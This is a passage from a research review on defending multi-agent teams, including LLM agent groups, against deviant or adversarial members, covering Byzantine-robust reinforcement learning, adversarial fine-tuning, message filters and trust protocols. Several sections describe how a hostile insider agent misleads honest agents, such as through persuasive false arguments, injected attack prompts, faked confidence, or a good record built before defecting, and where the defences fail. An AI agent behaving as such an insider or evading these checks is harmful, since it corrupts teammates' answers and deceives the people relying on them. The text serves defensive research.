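The most direct remedy for a team that has never met a deviant member is to include one in training. Li, Guo and colleagues (2023) did this in *Byzantine Robust Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning as a Bayesian Game*, and their method also taught agents to work out which partner is faulty. "Byzantine" is a distributed-computing term for a component that may fail in any way, including by working against the system.

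At the start of each episode, every agent has a hidden type, which is either cooperative or adversarial. At most one agent is adversarial, and it learns to make the team fail. The others know neither who it is nor whether there is one. Let $\theta$ stand for the types of all the agents, $V_\theta$ for the return the team can expect given those types, and $\hat\pi$ for the adversary's policy. Earlier methods of robust training in effect looked for the policy

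$$\arg\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{\theta \sim p(\theta)}\Big[\min_{\hat\pi} V_\theta\Big],$$

where $p(\theta)$ is the probability of each combination of types before the episode begins. An agent trained this way treats all its partners with a fixed degree of suspicion. Li and colleagues replaced $p(\theta)$ with $p(\theta \mid h_i)$, the probability given everything agent $i$ has observed so far, so suspicion can rise when a partner acts strangely and fall when it cooperates.

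Calculating this probability exactly would require the partners' policies, so each agent instead has a network that estimates it from the agent's own history. The training program corrects these estimates using the true types, but after deployment the agent has only its own observations.

These beliefs allow a frozen policy to treat partners differently. In the earlier invented example, advancing earned 10 points if the partner advanced too and lost 5 if it held back, while holding back always earned 2. If the agent thinks there is a probability $b$ that its partner is an adversary that will hold back, advancing earns on average

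$$10(1-b) - 5b = 10 - 15b,$$

which is more than 2 only if $b$ is below 0.53. An agent with beliefs would therefore stop advancing once $b$ passed this threshold.

Li and colleagues proved that, given unlimited time, exact beliefs converge on the truth and that agents using them do at least as well against the worst adversary as agents with fixed suspicion. Real episodes are short and the beliefs are estimates, so the experiments matter more than the proof. One of the three tasks was a StarCraft battle of four marines against three, so the team could spare a member. The result is therefore better evidence of how the healthy marines responded than the result of Lin and colleagues' even battle.

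For each defence, the researchers trained a new adversary against the finished team and let it take over each member in turn. Teams with beliefs scored close to the maximum possible under attack in all three tasks. They did about as well as teams that knew the true types, and they cooperated as well as ordinary MAPPO teams when nobody deviated.

In the battles, an adversary that walked away drew two marines trained with MADDPG or M3DDPG out of the fight, leaving the last one to face three enemies. Among marines trained against adversaries but without beliefs, two wounded ones retreated when the adversary advanced, as if an ally had come to relieve them, and the enemy killed a third marine. Marines with beliefs kept concentrating their fire and shielding wounded teammates. The method assumes that a member is either sound or faulty for a whole episode, so it doesn't cover one that breaks down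 halfway through.

Ju and colleagues tried a simpler version of the same remedy on language models. They collected conversations in which their trained insider attacked the honest agents. For each honest agent's turn, they had the model write several replies. They labelled a reply consistent if it gave the same answer as the agent had given at that point in a debate without the insider, and swayed otherwise. They then fine-tuned the model on about 5,700 pairs to prefer consistent replies to swayed ones.

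Training raised the honest agents' accuracy under attack from 25.4% to 68.8%, and their accuracy without an attack rose slightly, from 68.9% to 71.3%. It also raised their accuracy against an attacker they had not met, Bozdag and colleagues' persuader, from 42.8% to 68.1%, so they had learned something more general than how to recognize one insider's style.

This supports the idea that both kinds of team are vulnerable partly because their training did not prepare them for hostile partners. Ju and colleagues' result is the weaker one, because they did not retrain their insider after changing the honest agents, whereas Li and colleagues trained a new adversary against each defended team. A retrained insider might find arguments that still work, so 68.8% is only an upper bound on how well the honest agents would do against it. Ju and colleagues also tested this defence only in debates, not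 in the consensus game.

### Training the whole team with its attackers

Ju and colleagues fine-tuned one model and used it for every honest agent. Two related projects trained the members of a team together, as in multi-agent reinforcement learning. The first, *Evo-MARL* (Pan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), trained chains of three agents that analysed a problem, solved it and checked the answer. The researchers inserted attack prompts into the responses of a randomly chosen agent and every agent after it. During training, they recombined and altered the prompts at random and kept those that worked. The agents shared one network, and their reward depended mainly on whether the final answer was safe and partly on whether it was correct.

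In models with 1.5 billion parameters, the training lowered attack success on one set of harmful requests from 69% to 48%, and on two others from 22.6% to 17.4% and from 17% to 13%. Accuracy on mathematics problems rose from 43% to 48%. These gains are much smaller than those of Ju and colleagues, but the attackers and models also differed.

The second project, *AdvEvo-MARL* (Pan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), also trained the attackers by reinforcement learning, so the two sides adapted to each other. In one test, the researchers gave a random member of a three-agent team a malicious personality. The table shows how often teams of 7-billion-parameter models then produced a harmful answer.

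| Arrangement of the team | Untrained | Trained with attackers |
|---|---|---|
| Chain | 21.8% | 1.0% |
| Tree | 16.8% | 6.9% |
| Fully connected | 33.7% | 0% |

Training the defenders together made them about 12% more robust in this test than training them one at a time. Just instructing agents to question their input, as Huang and colleagues' Challenger does, was less dependable. It also lowered the rate to 0% in the fully connected team, but raised it from 16.8% to 38.6% in the tree.

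This is a partial exception to the gap noted earlier, because it puts a hostile member into a team of language models trained together. But the training was meant to make the team resist such members, so the result shows that joint training can make a team more robust but leaves open what happens when the training rewards only cooperation.

A team could also give a safe final answer even when many of its agents had behaved unsafely along the way. When the researchers inserted attack prompts into the messages of fully connected teams working on mathematics problems, training lowered the rate of harmful answers from 33.3% to 3.3%. But on average, 45.2% of the agents still behaved unsafely at some point, down from 67.8% before training. The teams evidently recovered from many bad messages without preventing them from spreading.

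Both projects measured harmful output, which an agent can often recognize from the text alone, but a wrong answer to a science question looks much like a right one. The results are therefore weak evidence on whether jointly trained teams could resist an insider like the one in Ju and colleagues' study, whose messages were harmful only because they were false.

### Training with varied partners

Training with many different partners can also make a team's members less dependent on one set of habits. The usual method is to train several agents that each follow one convention, then train a final agent to work with all of them. That agent learns to follow whatever its partner does, even if the partner could have switched to something better.

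*ConventionPlay* (Sriraman, Vasilaki and Loftin, 2026) added partners that could adapt to some conventions but not others, so the final agent could do well only by finding out what its partner could do. It learned to try a more valuable convention first and give way if the partner didn't follow. When conventions differed in value, the agent earned 10–50% more than competing methods if its partner was adaptable, and up to 5% less if its partner knew only one convention.

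The small loss came from the time the new agent spent testing its partner. In a simple matching game, this took three to six moves, while most of the other agents settled on their partner's convention within three. The gain was greatest in a manufacturing task where two agents had to divide the work. With adaptable partners, the new agent's normalized score was 53.7, compared with 14.5 for the best competing method. Agents trained only to follow tended to get stuck because each waited for the other to commit, much as Hayler and colleagues' Grok agents did at the bridge.

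Language models may get some of this variety from pre-training, because the text comes from many people who follow different conventions. No published study appears to have tested this directly, and the indirect evidence is mixed. Language-model agents adapt to their partners in repeated games, but many of those in Davidson and colleagues' maze failed to establish common ground. This suggests that pre-training gives models a wide range of conventions but doesn't reliably teach them to find out which one a partner is using, which is the skill ConventionPlay rewards.

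Neither kind of variety protects against hostile agents. In Sriraman and colleagues' study, all the partners earned the same reward as the agent under test. An agent that learns to give way to a partner that won't change could be an easy target for a deviant that insists on a bad plan. Pre-training data includes plenty of writing about liars and manipulators, but the honest agents in Ju and colleagues' study were still easy to mislead.

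### Filtering what agents hear

Filters limit which messages reach the agents without changing the agents. Ju and colleagues tested three filters, none of which comes from co-trained teams.

The oldest defence, W-MSR (weighted mean-subsequence-reduced), was designed for networks of simple machines that agree on a number by repeated averaging. Each machine ignores the $F$ highest and $F$ lowest values it receives, where $F$ is the largest number of liars it expects. If a liar reports a value above those of all the honest neighbours, only other liars can report higher ones, so the value is among the $F$ highest and the machine drops it. Values below the honest range are dropped for the same reason, so every value that remains lies within that range. A liar can still shift the average within the range but can't pull it outside.

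In CP-WBFT, from *Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System*, an agent adopts a neighbour's answer if the neighbour is more confident, and the group then chooses the answer with the highest average confidence. In the simplest version, agents state their own confidence. *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* (2026) points out that this assumes a hostile agent will report its confidence honestly.

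In self-anchored consensus (SAC), each agent scores its neighbours' replies and its own, and drops up to $F$ replies that score lower than its own. Because the receiver does the scoring, a deviant agent can't raise its standing by claiming to be certain.

Ju and colleagues had to adapt all three. Answer options have no highest or lowest value, so in debates their version of W-MSR dropped the dissenting reply with the least support. For CP-WBFT, they calculated confidence from the probabilities the model gave its own words, which is harder to fake than a stated number. They then hid the replies that came from less confident neighbours. They omitted the final step, in which the group chooses one answer. The table shows the results in percent. The insider was the same as before and had not trained against any of the defences.

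| Defence | Debate accuracy, no insider | Debate accuracy, trained insider | Agreement, no insider | Agreement, prompted insider | Agreement, trained insider |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68.9 | 25.4 | 45.8 | 32.4 | 14.0 |
| W-MSR | 68.4 | 46.1 | not tested | 46.9 | 23.3 |
| CP-WBFT | 67.9 | 32.3 | 71.5 | 41.4 | 13.8 |
| SAC | 68.3 | 36.8 | 25.1 | 29.4 | 13.7 |
| Training against the insider | 71.3 | 68.8 | not tested | not tested | not tested |

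In the debates, W-MSR recovered nearly half of the accuracy lost to the trained insider, SAC about a quarter and CP-WBFT about a sixth. In the consensus game, only W-MSR helped against the trained insider. With W-MSR, agreement in groups with the prompted insider was slightly higher than in an undefended group without an insider, so a test using only the prompted insider would have made W-MSR look like a complete solution. But W-MSR may also have made agreement easier by leaving each agent only one position to consider. With an insider that moved at random, agreement reached 66.1%.

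SAC lowered agreement from 45.8% to 25.1% even when every agent was honest. This may be because no position in this game is better than another, so a score for quality gives agents little reason to prefer the same neighbour. In debates, where some answers are better than others, SAC did almost no harm when every agent was honest.

The filters probably fail for different reasons. W-MSR's guarantee depends on agents that average numbers, but a single message that gets through can persuade a language model. Its debate version also stops working once an honest agent has adopted the insider's answer, because that answer then has support. The same rule can filter out an honest agent that is the only one with the right answer, although Hussain and Nielbo found that one such peer greatly reduces the effect of a wrong majority. SAC relies on a language model to judge arguments that were designed to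 persuade language models. An insider trained to pursue one goal may be as confident in its next move as any honest agent, in which case a filter based on confidence would not detect it.

### Are language-model agents more sceptical?

CP-WBFT builds on the claim in *Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System* that language-model agents are more sceptical than traditional ones. If so, the filters would only need to strengthen an existing resistance. The evidence is that groups of seven language-model agents mostly reached the right answer even when six were supposedly malicious, whereas traditional groups failed with more than two or three malicious members.

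The six "malicious" agents, however, had the same ordinary, helpful prompt as the seventh and were not trying to mislead anyone. They ran on a weaker model, GPT-3.5-turbo, while the seventh ran on GPT-4o-mini. Each task had only ten questions, which the researchers picked because the weaker model tended to get them wrong. Even so, in fully connected groups the seven agents gave the right answer to mathematics questions 62.9% of the time before any discussion. If the stronger agent was always right, the other six were right 57% of the time. The researchers supplied the traditional agents' answers directly, so those agents did no reasoning.

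A second task, which tested whether agents responded appropriately to requests that might seem unsafe, was harder for the weaker model. In a star with the malicious agents at the leaves, accuracy rose from 34.3% before discussion to 94.3% afterwards. With a malicious agent at the hub, it rose only from 22.9% to 34.3%. The groups seem to have improved because a stronger agent, whose messages reached all the weaker ones, persuaded them to accept a better answer, rather than because they were sceptical of bad answers. A malicious hub exploits the same openness to persuasion.

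The experiment therefore shows, at most, that a group of helpful agents can recover from honest mistakes if a more capable member is in a position to correct them. It doesn't show that language-model agents resist deviants better than traditional agents do.

### Learning whom to avoid

Besides filtering individual messages, an agent can learn from experience which partners to avoid. In *AEP*, Wang, Zhai and colleagues (2026) built a protocol for large networks of agents with different owners. Agents record their interactions in signed logs that others can check, and use these logs to compute trust and quality scores. When an agent needs help, it contacts only partners that are relevant, reachable and sufficiently trusted. Anything it receives goes through a safety check before being added to its memory.

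The researchers tested AEP on programming tasks in a network with 16 honest agents. The malicious agents behaved normally until another agent contacted them, and then returned corrupted information that looked harmless. With a malicious ratio of 0.4, the rate of contact with malicious agents fell from 0.5 early in the run to zero later, and the task score was 3.5% lower than without malicious agents. When agents instead broadcast their requests to everyone they knew, the score fell by 35%, or by 30% with an added filter for unsafe messages, and contact with malicious agents never declined.

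AEP's records serve a similar purpose to the beliefs of Li and colleagues' marines, since both help determine how far to cooperate with a partner based on its past behaviour. The idea of identifying the deviant therefore seems to carry over, although AEP stores the evidence in a log and the marines store it in a neural network. However, AEP relied on a safety check as well as avoidance. In a separate test without the check, every attempt to insert malicious information succeeded.

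The malicious agents were also easy to identify because they misbehaved whenever another agent contacted them. A deviant that first built up a good record would be harder to catch, and Abedini and colleagues' trust weights made groups easier to mislead when the deviant did this. Avoiding a malicious agent also requires other partners who can handle the request. A large network has them, but a member of a four-agent debate can only ignore the deviant.

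### The cost of not listening

An agent that ignores all its peers is safe from anything a deviant writes, but it can't learn from the others either. Suppose an agent is right on its own with probability $p$. If its peers are honest, it accepts their correction of a mistake with probability $c$, and if one is hostile, it gives up a correct answer with probability $m$. Let $d$ be the share of discussions with a hostile peer, and assume that honest peers never mislead the agent and hostile ones never help it. Listening then improves the agent's accuracy only if

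$$(1-d)(1-p)\,c > d\,p\,m.$$

With invented values of $p = 0.7$, $c = 0.5$ and $m = 0.6$, listening does more good than harm if fewer than about 26% of discussions include a hostile peer. If a defence lowers $m$ to 0.05 and leaves $c$ unchanged, the limit rises to 81%. If it lowers $m$ and $c$ by the same proportion, the limit stays at 26%, because the agent has become more stubborn but no better at telling good advice from bad.

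Stubbornness can still be useful when a group only needs to agree. In Ju and colleagues' star network with a stubborn agent at the hub, 80.4% of groups agreed without an insider and 88.1% did with one at a leaf. The agents in that game could agree on any position, so the stubborn hub could not be wrong. In a debate, the same hub would hold the group to any mistake the hub made.

Li and colleagues' marines largely avoided the trade-off because they adjusted their trust to what each partner did. It is less clear whether Ju and colleagues' fine-tuned agents did. Their training rewarded the answers they would have given in a debate without the insider, so they could have learned to reject the insider's arguments and still accept good ones from honest peers. Their accuracy without an attack did not fall, but this is weak evidence that they still listen to peers. Choi and colleagues found that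 discussion adds little to accuracy beyond a vote, so agents that had stopped listening altogether might have scored about as well.

Hussain and Nielbo's test would help settle the matter, because it measures resistance to wrong answers and acceptance of corrections separately. In their experiments, only working through the question first could improve both, and fine-tuning gave Ju and colleagues' agents no more opportunity to do that.
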